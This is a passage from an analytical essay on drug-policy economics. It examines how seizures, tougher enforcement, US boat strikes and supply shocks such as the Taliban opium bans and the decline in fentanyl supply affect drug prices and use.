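The amount of cocaine that authorities seize depends on both how much traffickers ship and what share is caught. If traffickers ship 1,000 tonnes and lose a fifth, authorities seize 200 tonnes. If they later ship 4,000 tonnes and still lose a fifth, authorities seize 800 tonnes. Officials can then announce record seizures, even though each kilogram faces the same risk as before and four times as much cocaine gets through.

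Seizures can also fall when enforcement is working. Smugglers who fear capture may switch to a safer but more expensive method, which raises the price while the authorities catch less. Reuter and colleagues therefore judged interdiction by its effect on the gap between export and import prices, and treated both the quantity seized and the share seized as flawed measures.

Prices can fall even when seizures rise. US cocaine seizures rose from less than 2 tonnes in 1981 to more than 25 tonnes in 1985, while estimated imports rose by 150 per cent. The authorities were therefore seizing a larger share of the cocaine, but the import price still fell sharply.

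Recent figures show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Worldwide cocaine production reached 3,708 tonnes in 2023, about a third more than in 2022, according to UN figures reported by NDTV. Seizures reached 2,275 tonnes, up 68 per cent in four years. Taken at face value, these figures mean the authorities seized 61 per cent of the cocaine produced, and traffickers had to make 2.6 kilograms for every kilogram they delivered.

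The real share is probably lower, because the production estimate is for pure cocaine, while seized cocaine often contains other substances. Production is also hard to measure, and part of the increase in 2023 came from new data on how much cocaine a given area of coca yields.

Rising seizures may still have limited the cocaine supply. According to ThePrint, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime said in its report on 2021 that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained supply to some extent. That argument is harder to make now that cocaine has become cheaper and purer. The office's *World Drug Report 2026* put production in 2024 at about 4,100 tonnes, four times the level of a decade earlier, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Seizures may have kept the price from falling further, but they did not make cocaine scarce.

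In Europe, too, seizures and use have both risen. UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports that seizures in Western and Central Europe increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, while consumption rose sharply. In 2024 traffickers began to move away from large shipments, which they had often hidden in fruit cargoes. If European seizures now fall, this change of method will be as plausible an explanation as a decline in the trade.

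### When seizures increase traffickers' revenue

Seizures sometimes coincide with a shortage. In 2006 the Colombian government shifted from destroying coca crops to intercepting shipments and destroying cocaine laboratories. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo report in *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2019) that annual cocaine seizures in Colombia rose from 127 tonnes in 2006 to 203 tonnes in 2009, while the supply left after seizures fell from about 520 tonnes to 200. Over the same period, the US price per pure gram rose from about $135 to $185 for purchases of up to two grams, and from $40 to $68 for purchases of 10 to 50 grams.

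Seizures increased by only 76 tonnes, so they cannot alone explain a fall of 320 tonnes. The rest was a drop in estimated production, some of which may be due to the raids on laboratories.

The two American prices also allow a rough test of pass-through. The price of the larger purchases rose by $28 a gram, or 70 per cent. Additive pass-through would have raised the $135 street price to $163, and multiplicative pass-through to about $230. The actual price was $185, which fits a mixture of the two, although dealers' other costs may also have changed in those three years.

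With an elasticity of −0.5, a price rise from $135 to $185 would cut consumption by about 15 per cent but increase buyers' total spending by about 17 per cent. Castillo and colleagues argue that Mexican cartels, which buy Colombian cocaine and smuggle it into the United States, fight over this extra money because no court will settle their disputes.

Mexico's homicide rate nearly tripled between 2005 and 2010, while Colombian supply fell. These trends alone don't show that the fall in supply caused the killings, because President Felipe Calderón was also waging a campaign against the cartels. Castillo and colleagues therefore used monthly data from December 2006 to December 2010. Colombian seizures vary from month to month with the luck and skill of the police there, which should have little to do with events in Mexico. After allowing for long-term trends, they checked whether homicides in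 Mexico rose in the months when Colombia seized more.

A 1 per cent increase in Colombia's monthly seizures was associated with an increase of 0.06 to 0.09 per cent in Mexico's homicide rate, and of 0.12 to 0.16 per cent in the fifth of municipalities closest to the US border. A month in which Colombia seized 50 per cent more than usual would therefore have had roughly 3 to 5 per cent more homicides across Mexico. Violence rose more in places with two or more cartels, but not in places with only one. Castillo and colleagues estimate that the fall in Colombian supply accounts for 10 to 14 per cent of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009.

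The location of the violence supports their explanation, since a cartel without rivals has nobody to fight for the extra revenue. But they measured homicides rather than the cartels' income, and they had to assume that Colombian seizures affect Mexico only by making cocaine scarce. A lost shipment might also start a quarrel over who should pay for it. Higher revenue may not mean higher profit, because some of the money goes to replace lost cocaine.

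Mejía, one of the three researchers, pointed out another difficulty in his 2014 commentary. Most studies find that tougher enforcement has little or no effect on drug prices, so it is puzzling that enforcement should cause violence by raising them. Part of the answer may be that these effects occur on different time scales. A surprise seizure can leave cartels short of cocaine for a month and give them a reason to fight, even if replacement shipments soon bring the price back down.

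Seizures can also benefit coca growers, because traffickers who lose more cocaine must order more to replace it, so long as users keep buying nearly as much as before. Reuter and colleagues concluded in 1988 that American interdiction had probably increased the export earnings of cocaine producers in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru.

### The US strikes on suspected drug boats

Since September 2025 the US military has gone beyond seizing cargoes and has destroyed boats it suspects of carrying drugs. By 21 June 2026, the date of the last strike recorded in Winkie and Lybrand's *The US military hasn't blown up an alleged drug boat*, it had hit at least 67 boats and killed at least 221 people. Legal analysts have condemned the strikes as executions without trial. For traffickers, the strikes add a risk of death to the ordinary risk of losing the boat and the drugs.

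The boat strikes appear to have raised cocaine prices only briefly. In November 2025 the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), Terry Cole, said that the price of a kilogram had risen by 30 to 45 per cent and that boat captains, engines and larger boats had become more expensive (Deseret News, 2025). A later DEA assessment, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report* (2026), found that the strikes had disrupted smuggling and raised prices in the first two months, but that prices had since returned to their earlier level.

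The DEA's analysts attributed the reversal to adaptation by smugglers, who switched from speedboats to larger vessels and stayed close to the coast, where US forces are less likely to fire. They also flew more cocaine east to Guyana and Suriname. According to the assessment, traffickers on Colombia's La Guajira peninsula paid officials for the locations of US ships and launched their boats once the ships had left.

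Replacement cost helps explain why even a deadly campaign has so little effect on price. Suppose four crew members each demand an extra $100,000 for the risk of being killed, and their boat carries 700 kilograms, close to the size of one load the US Coast Guard found in May 2026. The extra pay comes to about $570 a kilogram, which would raise the Florida price of $13,000 to $15,000 a kilogram by about 4 per cent. On the street, where a gram costs around $100, it would add 57 cents a gram under the additive model. An Ecuadorian naval intelligence official told reporters that the cartels do not mind paying five or even ten times as much for transport.

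Even the early price rise might have meant little to users. At current Florida prices, an increase of 30 to 45 per cent is about $4 to $6 a gram. That would raise a $100 street price by roughly 4 to 6 per cent if sellers passed on the dollar increase (additive pass-through), but by 30 to 45 per cent if they passed on the percentage increase (multiplicative pass-through).

Seizure figures are no help in judging the campaign. Winkie and Lybrand found that the Coast Guard had seized less cocaine at sea since the strikes began. That could mean less was coming by sea, but one US official cautioned that the cartels were probably using new routes. Purity is more informative because it tends to fall when supply tightens. Pentagon officials told senators in June 2026 that it remained high.

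The Florida price is about half what it was five years ago, which suggests that cocaine has become more plentiful, probably in large part because of increased production. The economist Xinming Du argues that the amount grown now matters more to the total flow than the amount intercepted. Her research links Colombia's cocaine boom to between 1,000 and 1,500 additional US overdose deaths a year. That finding complicates the simplest version of the additive model, in which cheaper coca should hardly affect American users. Because production has grown so much, the price might have fallen even further without the strikes, and the DEA's comparison of prices before and after them cannot rule that out.

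## How much does a ban achieve, and how much does tougher enforcement add?

The boat strikes added force to a ban that the United States had already enforced for decades, so their small effect on price is poor evidence about what the ban itself achieves. Miron's estimate that street cocaine costs two to four times its legal price compares a ban with no ban. A government that already has a ban is deciding whether to enforce it more heavily, and the gain from that may be much smaller. Once a good is illegal and some police are looking for it, sellers have already lost access to courts, advertising and efficient machinery, and doubling the number of police doesn't impose those losses again.

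### Alcohol under Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks. Federal law did not punish drinking, and the federal government employed at most a few thousand agents to enforce the ban nationwide. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. Prohibition is therefore a fair test of a ban with modest enforcement, though a limited one, because nobody recorded how much people drank.

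Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated how much people drank using deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They measured how each varied with recorded consumption when alcohol was legal, then applied the same relationship to the Prohibition years. By their estimate, consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. It hardly changed when Prohibition ended and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

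Drinking did not jump when the ban ended in 1933, which could mean that the ban was no longer holding it back. But many people could not afford to drink more in the depths of the Depression, and governments immediately taxed and licensed the legal trade.

All four measures have weaknesses. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, so deaths from it in 1921 partly reflect drinking before the ban. Cirrhosis deaths had also been falling before 1920, while many states were already dry and wartime rules restricted brewing and distilling. Arrests depend on what the police choose to do. Poisonous bootleg liquor may have killed people who drank no more than before. None of the measures tracks moderate drinkers well.

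Later researchers disagreed about how much Prohibition achieved. Dills and Miron (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, allowed for other influences on cirrhosis and concluded that Prohibition had reduced it by only about 10 to 20 per cent. The historian Jack Blocker judged the ban more favourably in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006). He noted that legal consumption just after repeal was less than half its level before the ban, and took this as a sign that Prohibition had changed people's habits. The Depression may also explain some of the fall in consumption.

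Price records are even scarcer. The main contemporary source is a 1932 study by the economist Clark Warburton. He found that drink cost several times as much under Prohibition as before the First World War, though general prices had also risen by about 70 per cent. By his estimates, people drank about 70 per cent less beer but slightly more spirits. This fits the risks and prices model. A lorry of beer carries far less alcohol than a lorry of whisky, so the risk of losing the lorry adds more to the cost of each drink of beer.

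Federal spending on enforcement rose during the 1920s, and so did drinking. That may mean the extra money achieved little, or that officials spent more because drinking was rising.

Early bans on other drugs may also have worked mainly by deterring people who would not break the law. Caulkins and Reuter suggest this as one explanation for the decline of the American cocaine and heroin markets between 1900 and 1930. Later increases in enforcement had to deter those who remained, who were willing to use a black market.

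Miron notes that taxes on alcohol and cigarettes can double or triple the price without creating a black market. His estimate of how much the ban raises the price of cocaine overlaps with that range, so on his figures a heavy tax might achieve much of the same increase. But a tax would not have the same effect on people who avoid cocaine because it is illegal.

### The ivory ban and the demand for a banned good

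*An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders* (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004) describes the standard prediction that when a ban discourages buyers as well as sellers, people buy less of the good, but its price may rise or fall. Sellers' risk pushes the price up, while stigma and buyers' fear of punishment push it down.

The ivory ban may be an example of the second effect. In October 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, agreed to ban international commercial trade in African elephant ivory. Poachers had roughly halved the number of African elephants over the previous decade. After the ban, the price of tusks fell steeply in much of Africa, and poaching declined in several countries, notably Kenya. American and European buyers had largely left the market, partly because campaigners had publicised the killing.

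The fall in African ivory prices does not prove that demand fell, because riskier smuggling alone would make dealers abroad pay less for tusks in Africa. Kenya had also armed its rangers and received more foreign money for conservation, so stricter protection may account for some of the decline in poaching.

Poaching surged again around 2010 despite the ban, as incomes grew in China, where some domestic sales were still legal. In surveys, Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin found that raw ivory there cost about $2,100 a kilogram in 2014 but only about $730 in early 2017, after the government announced it would close the legal market. This fall is better evidence of weaker demand because it happened where the final buyers were. A slower economy and a campaign against official corruption, which made expensive gifts risky, probably also contributed.

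Ivory is unusually exposed to this kind of pressure because its owners want to display it and nobody is physically dependent on it. A ban would probably reduce demand much less for a good that people badly want and can use in private.

### More prisoners and cheaper cocaine

The United States greatly increased enforcement of its existing ban on cocaine. According to Kuziemko and Levitt, state and federal prisons held about 24,000 people mainly for drug crimes in 1980 and nearly 400,000 in 2000. Caulkins and Reuter consider it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Yet cocaine cost only about a quarter as much in 2005 as in 1985, after adjusting for purity and inflation.

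Heroin followed a similar course. Reuter reports in *Is Prevalence an Appropriate Target for Drug Policy?* that the prices of both drugs fell by about 70 per cent between 1980 and 2005, while the number of people locked up for drug offences rose about tenfold.

Total arrests are a misleading measure of the pressure on cocaine sellers, because about half of all American drug arrests are for marijuana possession, which very rarely leads to a jail sentence. The number of prisoners is more relevant because most were involved in selling, but it has to be compared with the size of the market. In the early 1980s the cocaine trade may have grown faster than the number of imprisoned sellers, so each seller's risk could have fallen. After 1988 the estimated number of heavy users declined while the number of prisoners kept rising, so the risk per seller almost certainly rose.

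The fall in price is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the model. Suppose a quantity of cocaine sold for $100 in 1985, and $10 of that paid sellers for the risk of prison. If the risk rose fivefold and sellers wanted the same pay for each year in prison, that $10 should have grown to $50. But the whole price in 2005 was $25. Some other cost must have fallen, and sellers must also have spread the risk over more sales, accepted less money for it, or charged very little for it to begin with.

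### Did cocaine cost more where police arrested more people?

National trends mix the effect of enforcement with everything else that changed after 1985, so Kuziemko and Levitt compared states. Using data from 1983 to 1996, they tested whether cocaine prices fell less in states where enforcement increased more.

They calculated prices from the Drug Enforcement Administration's records of undercover purchases, which included more than 2,000 cocaine and crack purchases in a typical year, and adjusted for the size and purity of each purchase. They measured enforcement by the number of drug arrests per resident and the share of those arrests that ended in prison. They also allowed for permanent differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and local conditions such as unemployment and income.

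The table gives their sample averages and the price effect they calculated from the change in each measure.

| Measure | 1985 | 1996 | Effect on cocaine price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug arrests per 100,000 residents | 460 | 600 | 6% to 11% higher |
| Share of drug arrests leading to prison | 2.6% | 6.1% | 1% lower to 4% higher |
| Both together | | | 5% to 15% higher |

Multiplying the two measures shows that the number of people sent to prison per resident roughly tripled. A price increase of 5 to 15 per cent is a small effect for such a large rise in imprisonment. With a price elasticity of −0.5, it would reduce cocaine consumption by about 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. Kuziemko and Levitt mainly assumed an elasticity of −1, which gives a reduction of 5 to 15 per cent, but they stress that nobody knows the true elasticity with confidence.

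The effect came almost entirely from arrests. The estimates for the risk of prison after an arrest were never statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. Perhaps dealers notice when police arrest their neighbours but know little about what happens later in court. The data may also be too noisy to show an effect.

A correlation between arrests and prices can overstate or understate the effect of enforcement. If cocaine becomes more popular in a state, its price may rise, and police may arrest more people because there is more dealing. Enforcement would then appear to raise the price even if it had no effect. If police instead respond to cheap cocaine by making more arrests, the correlation would hide a real effect.

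The price data are also fragile. Kuziemko and Levitt discarded the highest and lowest 5 per cent of prices in each year and found that including every recorded purchase produced nonsensical results. When they allowed each state to have its own long-term trend, the estimates became too imprecise to interpret. The published range is wider than the 10 to 15 per cent in their 2001 working paper. Even so, Reuter called their study the only high-quality published one on the question. It provides reasonable evidence that tougher enforcement raised prices somewhat, though its evidence on the size of the increase is rather weak.

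### Evidence from other studies

Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed research on whether extra enforcement raises prices at the stage of the trade it targets. A crackdown on wholesalers, for example, should affect wholesale prices first. They found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raised even those prices, let alone the prices users pay. They accepted, however, that prohibition itself makes drugs far more expensive than they would be in a legal market.

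The review covers only a few studies, which measured enforcement and its results in many different ways and all had serious problems. A lack of evidence from such studies does not show that extra enforcement has no effect. But if the effect were very large, at least some of these studies should have detected it clearly.

People-smuggling into the United States provides evidence from outside the drug trade. Many Mexican migrants who cross the border illegally hire a smuggler. Gathmann (2008), in *Effects of enforcement on illegal markets*, combined migrants' crossing records with statistics on border enforcement and found that tighter control raised smugglers' fees by only 17 per cent and left demand for smugglers unchanged.

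These fees understate the burden of enforcement on migrants, who moved to remote crossing places where the journey took longer and was more likely to kill them. An earlier version of the study, Gathmann's *The Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (2004), estimates that these costs of avoiding patrols were about three times the direct effect on fees. Drug buyers do not usually face anything so severe, but tougher enforcement may also make buying slower and more dangerous for them in ways that price records do not show.

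A weakness of the comparison is that the government may send more patrols where more people want to cross, so fees could rise because of higher demand rather than the patrols. The results also changed between versions. The 2004 paper reported that enforcement had more than tripled over fifteen years while fees rose by at most 30 per cent, and that demand for smugglers responded strongly to price. The 2008 finding of unchanged demand may mean that two effects cancelled out, since higher fees discourage migrants from hiring a smuggler but heavier patrols make one more useful.

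Comparisons between countries give tougher enforcement a little more support. Drug sellers charge more per gram for small quantities, and Caulkins and Reuter describe the pattern with a simple formula. If V is the price of a purchase and q is the amount of pure drug in it, then

V = k · q^b

where k sets the general price level. When b is 1, the price per gram is the same for any quantity. A smaller b means a bigger mark-up each time a dealer divides his stock. For a purchase one-tenth the size, the price per gram is higher by a factor of 10^(1 − b).

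For cocaine, b is estimated at about 0.87 in the United Kingdom and between 0.72 and 0.83 in the United States. Dividing cocaine into lots a tenth the size therefore raises the price per gram by about 35 per cent in Britain and by between 48 and 92 per cent in America. The model predicts this difference if American dealers face more risk from the police, but they may also face more violence. The pattern is less clear for heroin. An older set of American estimates is almost identical to the British figure, while newer ones show much larger American mark-ups.

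### Why did prices fall while risk rose?

Most of the fall in cocaine's price came in the 1980s, and a slower decline followed. No single explanation fits both periods well.

Cheaper trafficking is the most plausible cause of the early fall in cocaine prices. Consumption rose as prices dropped, which Kuziemko and Levitt read as a sign that suppliers had become more efficient. A drop in demand would have lowered both. Caulkins and Reuter note that over the decade smugglers also shifted from Miami to the south-western border, while retail selling moved from nightclubs, where fairly wealthy people supplied their friends, to street corners with full-time dealers. In a larger market, each buyer also knows more sellers and can push them to compete on price.

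Lower smuggling costs probably don't explain the whole fall in cocaine prices. Importing made up only 12 per cent of the cost of cocaine in 1990, so most of the fall must have come from cheaper distribution within the United States, unless savings at the border also lowered costs further down the chain. Caulkins and Reuter also point out that American cocaine prices have moved more closely with American heroin prices than with European cocaine prices, which suggests a common cause inside the country. One possible cause in the 1980s is enforcement swamping, in which a market grows faster than enforcement, so each seller's risk falls.

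Less violence may explain part of the later decline in cocaine's price, but compensation for physical danger made up only a third of cocaine's cost in 1990, so even eliminating it would have lowered the price by only a third. Violent crime also began to fall only in the early 1990s, so it can't explain the steep price drop before then.

If violence did make cocaine more expensive, enforcement might sometimes make it cheaper. In a theoretical model by Caulkins, Reuter and Lowell Taylor, prison or murder removes the most violent dealers, so the others have less to fear and can charge less. There are no good data on whether this happened.

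Prison may also have lowered the pay that dealers demanded. People leaving prison often struggle to find legal work, so some return to dealing. A policy that leaves many people with criminal records could therefore increase the supply of dealers who will work for low pay. Caulkins and Reuter consider this mechanism likely but do not measure it.

Dealers may also have failed to respond fully to the higher risk because they misjudged it. Caulkins and Robert MacCoun argued for this view and suggested that such misjudgment weakens the link between enforcement and prices. The evidence for this view comes mostly from psychology experiments rather than from dealers. Kuziemko and Levitt report some evidence against it, since the wages of the Chicago gang's street sellers rose when dealing became more dangerous.

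Ignorance of the risk also doesn't seem to fully explain a change that lasted twenty years. The 1990 study of dealers in Washington, DC, found that street sellers of cocaine and heroin spent about a fifth of their time locked up. Almost all of them must have known that dealing could lead to prison, though they may still have expected to be luckier than their friends.

Prices may also have been slow to respond to tougher enforcement because, as Boyum points out, drug businesses rarely make an accounting loss. Dealers who charge too little for their risk can therefore stay in the trade and hold down the price for everyone else. This could explain why prices failed to rise for some years, but not why they fell by three-quarters.

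Fewer people were using cocaine after 1990, but falling demand does not clearly explain what happened to the price. In the basic price equation, demand should not affect the price, because the cost per unit is the same however many units suppliers sell. Falling demand would reduce the price if the suppliers with the highest costs left first. But with fewer sales and the same number of police, the risk on each sale should rise, which would push the price back up.

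### How much enforcement is enough?

Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a modest level of enforcement, roughly the American level of 1980, may produce most of the benefits of prohibition. They think tougher enforcement in an established market is a very expensive way to raise prices slightly further. They make an exception for new and small markets, where extra enforcement might still prevent rapid growth.

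The American ban on marijuana was lightly enforced. About 27,000 people were in state prisons for marijuana offences in 1997, while at least 1.1 million people sold the drug, by a survey estimate from a few years later. On those figures, sellers spent an average of one year in state prison for about every 40 years of selling, and Caulkins and Reuter suspect the true figure is closer to 100 years. Yet marijuana prices fell steeply after several states legalised it, which suggests that even this small risk, together with the other costs of working illegally, had kept the price well above its legal level.

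For harder drugs, Caulkins and Reuter propose cutting the number of drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000. That would still be tougher than policy under Ronald Reagan. Reuter says there is no reason to believe prices would fall as a result.

Kuziemko and Levitt's estimates suggest a small effect instead. If tripling prison admissions raised the price by 5 to 15 per cent, halving them might lower it by about 3 to 8 per cent. Consumption would then rise by about 2 to 4 per cent at an elasticity of −0.5. This assumes the effect works equally in reverse. The rise might be smaller if police made as many arrests as before but courts sent fewer people to prison, since arrests accounted for most of the estimated effect.

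The best objection to Caulkins and Reuter's conclusion is that cocaine might have become even cheaper without the extra enforcement. They accept that prices can fall in a market that is growing or becoming more efficient, even when enforcement is useful. Kuziemko and Levitt's results support the objection but suggest that the difference was small. If the price fell from $100 to $25 with the extra enforcement, and that enforcement raised prices by 5 to 15 per cent, the price would have fallen to about $22 to $24 without it.

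The true effect of tougher enforcement could be larger, because comparing states measures only the effect of enforcing the law more in one state than in another. If harsher federal sentences frightened smugglers who supplied the whole country, prices would have risen in every state at once, and Kuziemko and Levitt's method would have counted the rise as part of the national trend. Nobody has found a good way to measure this nationwide effect. It would have to be many times larger than the difference between states to offset the fall in price since 1985.

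## When has cutting supply worked, and for how long?

Tougher enforcement of an existing ban usually raises prices only slightly, but governments have occasionally made a drug scarce across a whole country, which economists call a supply shock. The table lists the best-documented cases. American prices are shown relative to a value of 100 in the year before the shock.

| Case | Price before | Price at its peak | What happened next |
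|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, United States, 1990 | 100 | 124 | Fell back within a few quarters |
| Methamphetamine, United States, 1995 | 100 | 159 | Fell back within months |
| Methamphetamine, United States, 1998 | 100 | 144 | Long decline resumed |
| Heroin, Australia, 2001 (pure gram) | $750 | $2,250 | $1,500 in 2003 |
| Opium, Afghanistan, 2001 (kilogram) | about $30 | about $300 | Ban collapsed that year |
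| Opium, Afghanistan, since the 2022 ban (kilogram) | under $100 | $780 in 2024 | $500 in 2026 |

These are annual averages, which hide short spikes. If a price triples for two months and is normal for the other ten, its average for the year is only a third above normal.

### Methamphetamine in 1995

In the mid-1990s, illegal producers made methamphetamine, a stimulant, mostly from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and asthma medicines. In mid-1995 the US government shut down two companies that seem to have supplied more than half of the precursors (the chemicals used to make the drug) that the country's methamphetamine producers used. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used Californian data to trace what followed.

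| Measure | Largest change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Complete within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
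| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell by 55 per cent. Because so many measures agree, this is some of the strongest evidence that a supply shock can reduce drug use. Hospital admissions stayed low for over a year after the price had recovered, so price alone is a poor guide to how long a shock lasts.

Surprisingly, crime did not fall with drug use. Higher prices may explain this. If use fell by half while the price tripled, total spending on methamphetamine rose by 50 per cent, so people who stole to pay for the drug had no less reason to steal. Dobkin and Nicosia found no clear rise in crime either, except possibly in robbery.

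Producers eventually found other sources of precursors. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, calls the benefits "rather fleeting" and argues that suppliers have too many ways to adapt. But a shortage that halves hospital admissions, even for part of a year, is a better result than most drug enforcement achieves.

The 1998 price rise followed new controls on pseudoephedrine products in late 1997. In six cities with good records, deaths in which medical examiners mentioned methamphetamine fell by 23 per cent between 1997 and 1998, compared with 1 per cent for cocaine and 5 per cent for heroin. That suggests the controls had some effect. However, the methamphetamine count changed little between 1995 and 1996, although the earlier shock was larger, so it may not be a sensitive measure.

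### The cocaine shock of 1989–90

In six cities, cocaine prices rose by 24 per cent between 1989 and 1990, interrupting a decade of steep decline, and deaths involving cocaine fell by 30 per cent. Caulkins and Reuter note that arrests for heroin and cocaine offences, which had climbed throughout the 1980s, peaked in 1989 and fell when the market was disrupted.

The shock has at least two plausible causes. In August 1989 the Colombian government began an all-out campaign against the Medellín cartel, after gunmen murdered a leading presidential candidate. In October the United States began regulating potassium permanganate, a chemical that refiners use to purify cocaine. The two events came so close together that researchers can't separate their effects using annual prices.

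Neither event readily explains why deaths involving heroin also fell, by 22 per cent. Some of these deaths probably involved both drugs, but something unrelated to the cocaine supply may also have reduced deaths that year. The shock was brief, and according to Caulkins and Reuter, none of the spikes in cocaine's price between 1981 and 2007 lasted more than a few quarters.

### Did police cause Australia's heroin shortage?

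Heroin suddenly became hard to find in Australian cities around the start of 2001. The price per pure gram tripled, and two years later it was still twice its old level. Fatal opioid overdoses among people aged 15 to 54 fell from more than 900 in 2000 to fewer than 400 in 2001, and stayed near that level for several years. Some users switched to cocaine or methamphetamine, so total drug use fell less than heroin use.

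Researchers agree that the shortage was real but disagree about its cause. Those who credit the police point out that the government increased funding for drug enforcement in the late 1990s, and that officers then made several very large seizures and broke up important smuggling groups. Pollack also credits Australia's geography. The country has no land borders, and a few groups brought in much of its heroin from South-East Asia in large shipments, so losing one group mattered more than it would have in the United States.

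Sceptics argue that less heroin was available in the first place. The opium harvest in Myanmar, Australia's main source, had been shrinking, and some police intelligence suggested that Asian traffickers were moving into methamphetamine. Heroin use and overdose deaths also fell in British Columbia at about the same time, although Canada had not copied Australia's crackdown.

The Canadian evidence is less damaging to the police explanation than it first appears. The smuggling organisation that police broke up in Fiji in October 2000 had supplied both Australia and Canada, so its collapse could have reduced supply in both. A decline in harvests over several years also doesn't easily explain a shortage that developed within weeks. Policing probably helped cause the shortage, but it might have achieved much less if Asian traffickers had been eager to replace the groups that stopped supplying Australia.

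### The Taliban's opium bans

Afghanistan used to produce most of the world's opium, the raw material for heroin, and the Taliban have banned poppy growing there twice. The first ban, in July 2000, cut the area under poppy from about 82,000 hectares to 8,000 in one season. Much of what remained was in territory held by the Taliban's opponents. The price of opium rose about tenfold, but traders could sell from their stocks because the ban covered growing but not trading. Some observers suspected that the Taliban wanted to make those stocks more valuable.

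Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) recounts that the first ban collapsed a year later, after the US intervention. Nobody knows how long farmers would otherwise have obeyed it. The next crop was almost as large as the one before the ban. Because stocks lasted through the single lost harvest, the ban had only patchy effects on heroin users abroad.

The second ban, announced in April 2022, covers all narcotics and has lasted much longer than the first. The table combines figures from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), including those in its *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) and the 2026 survey.

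| Year | Area under poppy (hectares) | Opium produced (tonnes) | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | under $100 before the ban |
| 2024 | 12,800 | about 430 | $780 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | about 300 | $570 |
| 2026 | 43,300 | just under 1,500 | $500 |

The ban cut the planted area by 95 per cent and kept it there for three harvests, although drought contributed to the small crop in 2025. No other government in these cases sustained so large a cut for so long. But planting more than quadrupled in 2026.

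Poverty is probably the main reason. In surveys of three northern provinces, 85 per cent of households had been unable to replace their lost income, according to Euronews (2025). In *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise*, Bjelica (2026) reports that farmers described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Newsbeast reports that wheat barely covered the cost of growing it and that cotton prices had fallen by about two-thirds, which farmers blamed on Pakistan closing the border.

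The ban made poppy more tempting to grow. Before the ban, a hectare yielded about 27 kilograms of opium, worth less than $2,700. In 2026 the average yield was about 34 kilograms, worth $17,000 at that year's price, although farmers do not receive all of it. Good rain also helped growers. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) describes growers who hid small plots in cereal fields or walled compounds, and staggered their planting and harvesting to avoid detection.

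The Taliban reject the UN's figures. Their interior ministry said its forces had cleared more than 26,000 hectares of poppy in 2026, according to Associated Press' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). They say UNODC forgot to subtract this land and that the true area is about half its estimate. UNODC replies that its calculations already allow for eradication, as ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio* (2026) reports. Even if the Taliban are right, planting roughly doubled. By either estimate, cultivation remains far below its level before the ban, and UNODC says it is too early to tell whether opium is making a lasting return.

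Farmers elsewhere have replaced only part of the lost opium. Myanmar became the largest producer in 2023, with more than 1,000 tonnes, but KabulNow (2026) cites UNODC's view that no country has made up for the fall in Afghan production. Myanmar's farmers received about $365 a kilogram in 2025, more than double the 2019 price, and UN News (2025) reports signs that heroin from Myanmar is reaching markets that Afghanistan used to supply. Poppy growing may also be moving to Pakistan and Iran. Bjelica includes the accounts of two Afghans who had gone there to grow it.

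Heroin users abroad noticed little at first, mainly because traffickers had large stocks. Higher opium prices also added little to the cost of making heroin. Even at the 2024 peak, the roughly ten grams of opium needed to make a gram of heroin cost only about $7 more than before the ban. A real shortage could raise the street price much further, because buyers would compete for the remaining heroin.

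There are now early signs of such a shortage. Seizure data suggest stocks are running down, and UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* found indications that heroin supply is falling in Europe. Heroin-related treatment admissions fell in 17 of the 19 countries that reported figures for 2024, according to KabulNow. Admissions can also fall because users age or clinics have fewer places, so this is weak evidence of lower use. The UN has warned that traffickers and users may turn to synthetic opioids (Amu TV, 2026), so a successful opium ban could lead to more deaths among users.

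### Did fentanyl suffer a supply shock?

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin, is made from chemicals rather than poppies. In the United States, annual deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold over 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. Caulkins and Reuter, in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, put the fall at nearly half over two years.

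*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), by Kasey Vangelov, Reuter, Caulkins and colleagues, examines the fall in overdose deaths using American and Canadian government data and Reddit posts where drug users discuss what they can buy. It concludes that a major disruption to the fentanyl trade could explain much of the fall. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became scarcer and less potent. The average purity of the fentanyl powder that the Drug Enforcement Administration tested fell from about 20 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent in 2024.

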